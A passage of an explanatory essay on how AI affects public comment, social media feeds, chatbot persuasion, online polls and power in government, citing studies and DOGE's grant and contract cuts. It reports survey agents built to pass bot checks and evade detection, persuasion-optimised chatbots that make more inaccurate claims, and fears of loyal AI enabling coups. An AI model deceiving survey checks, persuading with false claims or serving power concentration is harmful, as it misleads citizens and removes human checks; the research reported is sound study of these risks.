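Institutions can try to put a barrier in front of submissions again, but few barriers separate applicants the way effort did. Suppose the 100 applicants in the example have software that writes their letters for free, and employers charge a flat fee for each letter. A letter is worth 4 to everyone, so at a fee of 3 everyone still sends one, and at a fee of 5 nobody does. Effort separated the applicants because the able needed less of it to write a letter. A fee can do this only if letters are worth less to the less able, for example because employers start with a short paid trial that exposes poor work. If the trial reduces the value of a letter to 1 for the less able, a fee of 3 keeps them out, but it also keeps out able people who don't have the money. Federal courts already charge a filing fee and waive it for people who can't afford it, and filings rose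 anyway. Raising the fee would mostly deter people who earn slightly too much for a waiver.

STOC's five-paper limit charges authors nothing and makes them choose their best work. It mainly restricts very productive researchers and those who write with many students, and it has no effect on newcomers who submit one paper each. A limit per person would miss most of the new lawsuits for the same reason, since 79 percent of the AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's sample. Courts can still deal with extreme cases one at a time. In November 2026, a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing his own documents in his case after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Such a ban shuts out almost nobody else, but it comes after the damage is done and takes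 up judges' time.

Identity checks would have helped against the fake comments of 2017. They don't stop a real person from submitting AI-written text under their own name, and they may silence people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee who wants to warn a regulator about their employer. STOC has stopped hiding authors' names from reviewers, partly so that authors have to stand behind their work. This may hurt unknown researchers if reviewers trust famous names more.

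Oral explanation comes closest to restoring the old signal, because explaining a proof is easier for someone who understands it. Each STOC submission needs a 20 to 30 minute video showing an author presenting the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. The conference could turn away a correct and important result because none of its authors can explain it. It could also turn away good researchers who speak English badly or find speaking on camera difficult, although STOC allows authors to request exceptions. A recorded talk is also weaker evidence than a live one, because an author can read out a chatbot's script and nobody can interrupt with a question.

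Listening also takes time. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would last about 690 hours, or seven hours for each of the 99 members of STOC's committee. Reviewers don't have to watch them. An agency with 20,000 comments would need more than 8,000 hours to hear each commenter for 25 minutes, so it could question only a small sample or the people whose comments seemed most important.

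## How do ranking systems and chatbots affect elections and public debate?

The few people who comment on an agency's draft rule are those who have heard of it and have time to write. Far more people vote in elections, which only require a mark on a ballot. For the result to mean much, voters need to know roughly what the government has done and what its opponents would do instead. They also need some idea of what other people think, because someone who has only heard one opinion may mistake a defeat for fraud. The losing side also has to accept the result, which is easier if it doesn't regard the winners as enemies.

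Voters pick up most of this from public debate, where people constantly try to change each other's minds. The political scientist Lisa Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep their authority, but that persuasion works as it should only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Learning systems now affect that information mainly by choosing which posts people see on social media, and by answering people's questions and arguing with them.

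### How a feed decides what comes first

Early social media feeds were chronological. They showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most platforms now use a feed algorithm, a learning system that predicts how a user will react to each available post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. A simplified version of the score is:

score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a reply × value of a reply)

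Suppose a post about the city budget has a 5 percent chance of getting a like from a user and a 0.2 percent chance of getting a reply. A post insulting the other party has a 3 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply. If the platform values both reactions at 1 point, the budget post scores 0.052 and the insult scores 0.040, so the budget post ranks first. If a reply is worth 10 points, the budget post scores 0.07 and the insult scores 0.13, so the insult ranks first. The predictions are the same, but the order changes because somebody at the company decided that replies matter more.

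The owner also chooses whether to include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, which kinds of post to rank lower, and which feed opens by default. The default matters a lot. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. In one large trial, 76 percent of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

In that trial, several hundred users also recorded the first 100 posts they would see in the chronological and algorithmic feeds (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues 2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations accounted for 27 percent of posts in the chronological feed but 11 percent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 percent. Conservative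 posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 percent of the feed, and liberal posts from 32 to 33 percent.

The conservative tilt appears to predate Elon Musk's ownership of the company, which began the year before. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the platform introduced it in 2016. A formula that rewards reactions can favour one side without anyone intending it, though an owner who knows about the tilt still has to decide whether to correct it.

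### Switching the algorithm off, and on

The best-known feed experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta, which owns both. In one of them, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. The sample included more than 20,000 people on each platform. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Another of the experiments showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics and also found no effect on attitudes.

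Gauthier and colleagues ran their trial on X without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants had already been using the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the trial tested the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

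Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on people's politics, just as on Facebook, but switching it on did. Among the roughly 1,200 people who started with the chronological feed, 25 percent of those moved to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. Those who moved also shifted their policy priorities 4.7 percentage points towards Republican ones, such as immigration and crime, and were 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. These estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on views of the investigations could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points. Neither party loyalty nor hostility towards the other party changed detectably.

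Gauthier and colleagues favor the explanation that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it changes which accounts people follow. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had spent the summer on the algorithm contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. If the same thing happened on Facebook, most users in the 2020 experiment had been following the algorithm's suggestions for years before researchers switched it off, so switching it off may not have removed its influence.

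This explanation is good but unproven. People who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but the records don't cover traits such as wanting to be in control. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. The trial ended about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, so the feed may work differently now.

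### Moving only the hostile posts

A chronological feed still shows users any insults posted by the people they follow. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tried a more precise change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a large language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension could move any post that had at least four of these features.

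The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension changed feeds only in the last seven days. For some participants, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut their exposure by 91 percent. For others, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 percent. The rest saw their normal feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder.

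Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. This comparison makes a small effect sound large, because the long-term rise has persisted for decades, while a week's warming may have faded within another week. The final survey came only a day after the experiment. Plausible values for the improvement also range from almost nothing to 4 degrees. Still, the effects went in opposite directions when the exposure did, which would be an unlikely coincidence if neither effect were real.

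Hostility probably changed in this trial and not in the others because Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to cause it, while a switch between feeds changes hundreds of things at once, some of which may cancel out. Results also depend on which questions a study asks. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions on current events, which are still forming, but none in party loyalty, which rarely changes in seven weeks.

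Each trial changed the feeds of some users and left everyone else's alone, so none could measure any effect of the algorithm on what politicians and newspapers write. If they have learned to write in the style that the algorithm ranks highly, a user who switches it off still reads what they wrote. This effect might be larger than any the trials measured, or it might be trivial.

A platform could adopt the hostile-post filter. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, a 2023 paper, had proposed building measures of antidemocratic attitudes into a feed's ranking objective. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they reposted, so the commercial cost may be small. Deciding which posts to demote is harder. Most people would agree on posts that support violence, but many voters sincerely oppose compromise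 with the other party, and a platform that demoted them for saying so would be taking a political side.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

Unlike a feed, which selects from what people have written, a chatbot can write an argument for one reader and answer the reply. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a large set of experiments on how well this persuades people.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to persuade them of it, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no such conversation, opinions moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. Among participants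 who talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift remained a month later.

In these experiments, personal information added less than one point to the AI's persuasive effect, despite the common worry that AI will persuade people by tailoring its case to each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared instructions based on theories of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Telling the AI to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

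Extra training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the predictor picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching a far larger commercial model. Organisations other than well-funded laboratories could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

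The drawback was lower accuracy. An AI model with web search rated the accuracy of the persuaders' claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims. The table compares the average condition with the researchers' estimate for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
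|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive kind.

Making false claims does not seem to make a chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. The UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. If so, a chatbot that had to check its claims would be somewhat less persuasive, mainly because it would have fewer claims to make.

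The *Nature* experiments, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion about candidates. About two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), and about a third of the effect remained a month later. People who had opposed the candidate shifted most. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, which 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections* describes as four times the effect of a traditional video advertisement.

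Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment before elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people, and found larger effects. In Massachusetts, where 500 people discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, the effects were in double figures. A plausible reason is that voters already knew more about Trump than about psychedelics. In every country, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones, even though all had instructions to stick to facts.

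These models are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive.

### Why the effect may shrink in a campaign

A 3-point rise in an average rating on a 100-point scale doesn't show how many votes changed, and it shouldn't be read as 3 percent. If 100 Harris supporters each raise their rating of Trump from 10 to 13, the average rises by 3 and no votes change. If three of them raise their rating from 0 to 100 and the rest keep theirs the same, the average also rises by 3, but three votes change.

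The experiments also paid people for their attention. Suppose a campaign invites a million voters to chat with its model and 2 percent of them talk for as long as the participants did. If their preferences move by 3 points and a third of that shift lasts until election day, the average lasting shift across the million is 0.02 points. An advertisement that moved all of them by a tenth of a point would have five times the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their findings, since the long, factual conversations that work best may be the hardest to persuade voters to have.

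In a campaign, opponents can run their own chatbots and attack the other side's. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with a chatbot that tried to correct an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against the participant's party reduced its effect on their beliefs by 28 percent. Most of the effect remained, but this was a single warning, and a campaign could repeat it for months.

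Studies also disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. In British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British result deserves more weight because the experiments were so large, at least for models told to argue with facts.

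The participants in Lin's experiments, however, knew that the AI would try to persuade them, while a voter who asks an ordinary chatbot about a candidate may not be on guard. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to such chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company behind a popular chatbot doesn't need to persuade anyone to start a conversation, so the calculation above hardly applies to it. Controlling what the chatbot tells people would give the company power, even if it never used that power in an election.

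### Chatbots in real campaigns

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with voters. But when the *Science* study appeared in December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

A campaign's use of a chatbot does not show whether the chatbot won it any votes. Voters also see advertisements, read the news and talk to their neighbours, so a candidate who used a chatbot and won might have won without it.

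A campaign could test whether chatbot messages affect turnout differently from ordinary texts by randomly choosing which of its supporters get each. US states keep records of who voted, so the campaign could easily compare turnout in the two groups. Those records don't show what people chose on the ballot, so researchers have to ask them, usually in a survey.

### Polls with invented respondents

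Politicians and voters rely on polls to learn what the public thinks between elections. Many pollsters survey people online and pay them a small fee. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes such surveys. It is given an age, income, education and home state, keeps track of its earlier answers, and makes believable typing mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of the questions that survey companies use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. It usually declined when asked to do something few humans can, such as recite the Constitution.

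A few fake responses can change the leader in a close poll. If 1,600 people split 808 to 792, the leader is one point ahead, and adding 17 fake supporters of the other candidate reverses the result. Westwood made this calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign and found that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed the leader. Polls that recruit people by randomly selecting home addresses are probably immune, because the pollster chooses whom to invite.

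The agent took these surveys outside any real panel of respondents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that filling in a survey from a link is much easier than joining a panel, building up a credible history there and escaping its checks month after month. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can verify the central claims. The objection is fair, even though the journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a large survey platform.

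In October 2026, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published better evidence in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey with hidden tests for AI agents to 211 people in person and to between 76 and 205 respondents on each of seven platforms. One test measured typing rhythm, and another put instructions in transparent text that software reads but people don't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one of the five best tests. The figure was 6 percent on Prolific, a difference that could be chance, and 41 percent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may be real people who looked things up or pasted in text.

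This also matters for the chatbot experiments, because Hackenburg and colleagues recruited their participants on Prolific. If the platform had as few fake respondents in early 2025 as it did in 2026, such respondents can't account for much of the results.

Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert with full knowledge of the tests to build an agent that could beat them. The agent was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. They conclude that such agents are unlikely to be common, because nobody would make money from them. But a government or campaign that wants a false headline doesn't need to make money from the surveys, and 52 responses at $6.23 each would cost it about $324. The main obstacle for such an attacker is the one Rothschild and colleagues describe: getting enough accounts into the panel and having the pollster pick them.

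### A machine in the middle

Language models can also help people find out what others think. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a model as a mediator between people in Britain who disagreed about public issues. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion. The model drafted several statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and presented the one with the most predicted support overall. Members then criticised the statement, and the model revised it.

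Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time. Groups were often less divided afterwards. The successful statements included some of the dissenters' views as well as the majority's. The margin over the human mediators is modest, but a model can serve thousands of groups at once.

In an earlier, less ambitious experiment, reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a heated online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase each message. The other person reported a better conversation, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak, though neither changed their mind about the policy. That willingness may be more useful to a democracy than persuasion, because people who still disagree after an election have to live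 with its outcome.

A group can agree on a statement that is false. Whoever sets up the mediating model can also steer the outcome by choosing how to combine the members' predicted rankings. A rule that favours the broadest support will produce a different statement from one that gives priority to the most unhappy member. In a group of five, a person who thinks the draft statement has dropped their objection can say so in the next round. With 5,000 people, the model would have to summarise the objections first and could lose the unusual ones, as can happen with comments on a draft rule.

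## Who gains and who loses power when a learning system is deployed?

The company behind a popular chatbot gains some power over voters, and learning systems shift power in other institutions too. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. Resistance matters here because software that takes over a task replaces people who might have refused to do it.

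Balance-of-power analysis means working out who can do what to whom, who depends on whose cooperation, and how a new system changes both. An analyst can do it on a sheet of paper, and needs to know more about the institution than about the software.

### How to do the analysis

The analyst starts by listing the parties, which should include people who never touch the software but are affected by its decisions, and anyone who profits from it, such as the WISeR vendors, who receive a share of the savings. For each party, the analyst writes down what it can do to the others (pay them, dismiss them, sue them, vote them out), whose cooperation it needs, what it can see, and whether it can leave. Then the analyst adds the new system and goes through the same points again.

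Suppose a delivery firm buys software to plan its drivers' routes. Before that, the manager depended on experienced drivers who knew which streets flood and which customers are never home before noon. The software records every stop, so the manager now sees more and a new driver can do the job within a week. Experienced drivers have lost bargaining power, even though their contracts haven't changed, because the manager is no longer very worried that they might leave.

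The analysis should also cover what happens after installation, including how the losers will adapt, because otherwise it will usually overestimate the winner's gain. The drivers might stop reporting shortcuts to the software, or join a union. The manager may also become dependent on the software company, which can raise its price once nobody at the firm can plan routes by hand.

### Older versions of the idea

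James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist* in 1788. He argued that written limits on each branch of government would fail unless the other branches had both the means and a motive to enforce them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Congress controls spending, the president can veto laws, and neither can easily dismiss a judge. Someone following Madison would ask who could block any new system's misuse, and whether they would want to.

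*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) summarises an argument by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that applies similar reasoning to the state and society as a whole. Acemoglu and Robinson call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. An "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights, while a "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough to crush opposition. Freedom survives in a narrow corridor between the two, where citizens can push back against a capable state. The state and its citizens both keep trying to expand their power, so a country can leave the corridor in either direction.

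*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) plots the paths of several countries. Britain and the United States stay in the corridor as state and society grow stronger together, China leaves it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ends up with a weak state and a weak society. The results match the book's classification, but this is at most weak support because the language model's training data probably included the book's claims. The British path illustrates how the state or society can gain power without the other losing it. For example, a tax office that catches more fraud can grow stronger at the same time as the citizens who can appeal against its decisions.

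"Balance of power" more often refers to rivalry between countries. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* uses the phrase this way, reporting that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China about 15 percent. Such figures help to show which country can build the most powerful systems, but not whether an American official can refuse an order or a Chinese citizen can complain about one.

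### When officials refuse an order

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn against them, and that loyal AI systems could reduce this dependence. This is one reason some researchers worry about AI-enabled coups. The same dependence on subordinates exists on a smaller scale in any government office.

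Suppose an agency has 1,000 posts, each held by a person, and an order fails if at least 300 of them refuse to carry it out. If the agency then fills 800 of the posts with software that never refuses, the order goes through even if all 200 remaining officials refuse.

The officials lose influence long before that point. If software fills a share *s* of the posts, a share 0.3 ÷ (1 − *s*) of the remaining officials has to refuse.

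| Posts filled by software | Officials left | Share of them who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 400 | 600 | 50% |
| 600 | 400 | 75% |
| 700 | 300 | 100% |
| 800 | 200 | Refusal can't stop the order |

In every row but the last, it takes 300 people to stop the order, but the number of colleagues who can decline to join them falls. At first 700 can decline. With 400 officials left, only 100 can, so if a leader promotes 101 loyal people, the others cannot stop the order.

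The example treats all posts as equal, but they rarely are. If ten of the last 200 officials control the payment system, those ten may be able to stop an order that the other 190 can't. Some of the power to refuse also passes to whoever supplies and maintains the software. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while still using its model to support military operations in Iran. The government depended on a supplier that could object, but it also had ways to penalize the supplier for objecting.

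Officials who can refuse unlawful orders can also obstruct lawful ones from a newly elected government, and corrupt officials can ignore an order to stop taking bribes. In such cases, software that carries out orders reliably would give power to voters as well as to the leader. That depends on whether courts, legislators and voters can still stop an unlawful order once officials no longer can.

### Two outsiders and 1,400 grants

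The US executive tested some of this in 2025. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit under Elon Musk that sent small teams into agencies to cut spending. The best-documented case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds research in subjects such as history and philosophy. The federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed what happened there from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

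Congress had spread the power to award grants among several people. The president appoints the agency's chair, but the Senate has to confirm the appointment. Outside experts and staff review each application, and then a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chair, who must normally wait for that advice before deciding. Chairs had followed the council's advice more than 90 percent of the time. The agency almost never took back a grant it had awarded. One official with about twenty years there could remember only "a couple" of cancellations.

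In early 2025 the president ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The agency's staff rated each Biden-era grant's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On March 12 two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Neither had experience in government or awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

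Fox then took the grants that the staff had marked as not applicable, pasted their short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He did not define DEI and limited the answer to fewer than 120 characters. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the applications. In early April, the agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

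The staff's main power in this process was their knowledge of the grants. They could in effect protect a grant by marking it as not applicable. DOGE would otherwise have needed people to read hundreds of descriptions and think of objections, but a chatbot let one person quickly produce an objection to each grant, so the staff's ratings no longer protected any of them.

The crucial change was that two outsiders, Fox and Cavanaugh, could choose which grants to cancel, and the agency's acting chair went along with it. The software probably did not decide the outcome. The acting chair testified that the aim was to "start afresh", and Fox and Cavanaugh told officials they were also looking for grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. A keyword search might have given them nearly as many excuses for cancelling grants.

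The people who lost their grants were in a poor position to resist. One plaintiff said the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her job to accept the grant. But three scholarly associations and the Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued the government. In May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, her order permanently bars the government from giving the cancellations any effect.

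Madison's arrangement therefore worked, but it took 13 months, and most of the individual plaintiffs' grant periods had ended by then. The ruling on DOGE's authority would have been the same if Fox had reviewed the grants by hand. ChatGPT mattered more as evidence, because the spreadsheets preserved the prompt and the answers. Fox thus left a written record for each grant, whereas an official who cancels a grant out of dislike can keep the reason private.

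The government also tried to gain similar power without AI. It cut billions of dollars in other grants by relying on a clause about agency priorities. In July 2026, a judge in Boston barred it from using the clause this way, in a case brought by 23 states (Casey 2026, *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause*).

### "Munchable" contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, has about 76,000 contracts with private companies. In February 2025 a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. Reviewing the department's contracts at an hour each would take about 475 people four weeks of full-time work. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, was given the job of sorting them and finished the first version of an AI tool for it on his second day.

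The tool labelled contracts "MUNCHABLE" if it rated them inessential. It used outdated models and gave them only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The instructions exempted "direct patient care" but left other important terms undefined and included no information about which contracts the law required. The tool estimated that more than a thousand contracts were worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged over 2,000 contracts, including part of the department's purchasing system.

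Lavingia said people reviewed every contract before anyone cancelled it, and that staff corrected the errors in contract values. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The department said its experts and senior staff made the decisions after several reviews. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Since the department would not explain its decisions, outsiders cannot tell how many of these it would have cancelled without the flag.

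The remaining staff kept some power because they could reject the tool's suggestions, but the tool determined which contracts they reviewed. At an hour per contract, about 13 people can check 2,000 flagged contracts in four weeks, so the department could do without the roughly 460 additional people a full review would have required. Officials also had little opportunity to object. Even before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the defence to 255 characters.

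Contractors began to adapt almost at once. Lavingia published his code in late March, and several contractors wrote to ask how to keep their contracts or why they had lost them. A company that knows the tool reads only the first few pages can put the words "direct patient care" there. Better models would make fewer mistakes about prices, but companies would still have a reason to word their contracts to suit the software. Congress struggled to find out what was happening. ProPublica reported that Democrats on the Senate veterans' committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had listed.

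DOGE also used AI to rewrite regulations and, according to a *Wired* headline that Farrell and Shalizi cite, put a college student in charge of the work. Faster drafting alone transfers less power than it seems to. An agency that wants to change a rule normally still has to publish a draft, answer significant comments and defend the result in court, and software can't consent for the public or a judge. The balance would change more if the agency could skip those steps or produce drafts faster than its opponents could read and challenge them.

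### The dispute over obedient software

Many of the people involved in these cuts expected AI to make much of the civil service unnecessary. Farrell and Shalizi recount that one of them asked someone close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. A belief like this can shift power before the technology exists, because leaving a post empty removes an official who could refuse an order, just as replacing that official with software would, although it also leaves the work undone.

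The clearest statement of the hope is Dean Ball's *Where We Are Headed* (2025), written shortly before he joined the White House and became the main drafter of its AI plan. Ball was writing mostly about companies, where a chief executive's instructions pass through layers of managers, some of whom misunderstand them, ignore them or obey them in a way meant to make them fail. He predicted that leaders will be able to say "jump" and millions of AI agents will ask "how high?" He noted "with interest" that this was happening just as Trump and the Republican Party were promoting unitary executive theory, which holds that the president should have complete control of the executive branch.

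Ball did not expect the agents to be perfect, and wrote that even 99 percent reliability is very different from 100. An office that makes a million decisions a year with 99 percent reliability gets 10,000 of them wrong. Human officials make mistakes too, but those who misunderstand an order will probably do so in different ways, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake before anybody notices.

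Bullock and colleagues consider a government in which AGI does most of the work. A single enormous system might direct information to wherever the agency needs it and handle many problems at once, overcoming the limits on human attention that concerned Herbert Simon. They think such a government could also be fairer. The US tax agency audits many low-income people who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for basic software to check. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich, who would then benefit less from being hard to audit.

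The same paper lists many dangers. A government with AGI might watch everyone, or become too complicated for anyone to understand. It might also grow weaker, because companies, criminals and ordinary citizens could use AI to hide what they do or to organise without the state. Bullock and colleagues therefore see a risk of leaving the corridor on either side.

Farrell and Shalizi mainly object that an agency does not have a single goal that software could pursue for its leader. Their example, taken from Simon, is the Work Projects Administration, which created public jobs in the United States during the Depression. It was supposed to help unemployed people immediately and to stimulate the wider economy, and these aims often conflicted. Suppose it could fund road repairs that employ 1,000 people this winter and lead to 200 jobs later, or a dam that employs 400 people this winter and leads to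 900 jobs later. If a job now and a job later count equally, the dam is better, by 1,300 to 1,200. If a job now counts double, the roads are better, by 2,200 to 1,700. Data about roads and dams cannot determine how much a job this winter should count.

This is a good reason to doubt that AGI could run an agency without politics. It is a weaker objection to Ball, whose prediction is about obedience. A president who wants the dam can have the software set to give later jobs more weight, and the change will apply in every office on the same day. In an ordinary agency, hundreds of officials make such small choices, so no one person controls them all. Software may let the leader make those choices in one place, even if the decisions get worse. If the leader doesn't specify the weight, the model's output will still favour one side, and some of the power will go to the company that trained it.

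The objection also doesn't show that officials would choose better. They have no formula for weighing a job now against a job later either, and a current language model can discuss the considerations as well as many of them can. The stronger argument for keeping people involved is that citizens can find out who made the choice, question that person and vote against whoever is responsible.

Officials also pass information to people outside their chain of command. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the US Air Force proposing an expensive vanity project. The Navy has planes too, so its staff can recognise the waste, and they have a reason to tell their friends in Congress. If software takes over the work in both services, Congress could lose its informants. Congress could also gain information, because software can record every step, but only if legislators have the right to see the records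 and enough staff to read them.

Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies with language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear. The events of 2025 are weak evidence for this, because DOGE used crude tools in a hurry and today's agents are far more capable. But McMahon's ruling against the humanities cuts rested partly on DOGE's lack of legal authority, which a better model would not have changed.

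### Watching the citizens

Rulers also need to know what citizens are doing, and watching them used to take a lot of people. Bullock and colleagues point out that a model can monitor camera footage continuously, whereas police normally look at it only after someone reports a crime. Easier monitoring can make old laws much harsher in practice. Drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police mostly ignore it even though it is illegal. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the US road safety regulator made the company recall it. If police used cameras to fine people for every such offence, citizens would lose a freedom they have in practice but not in law.

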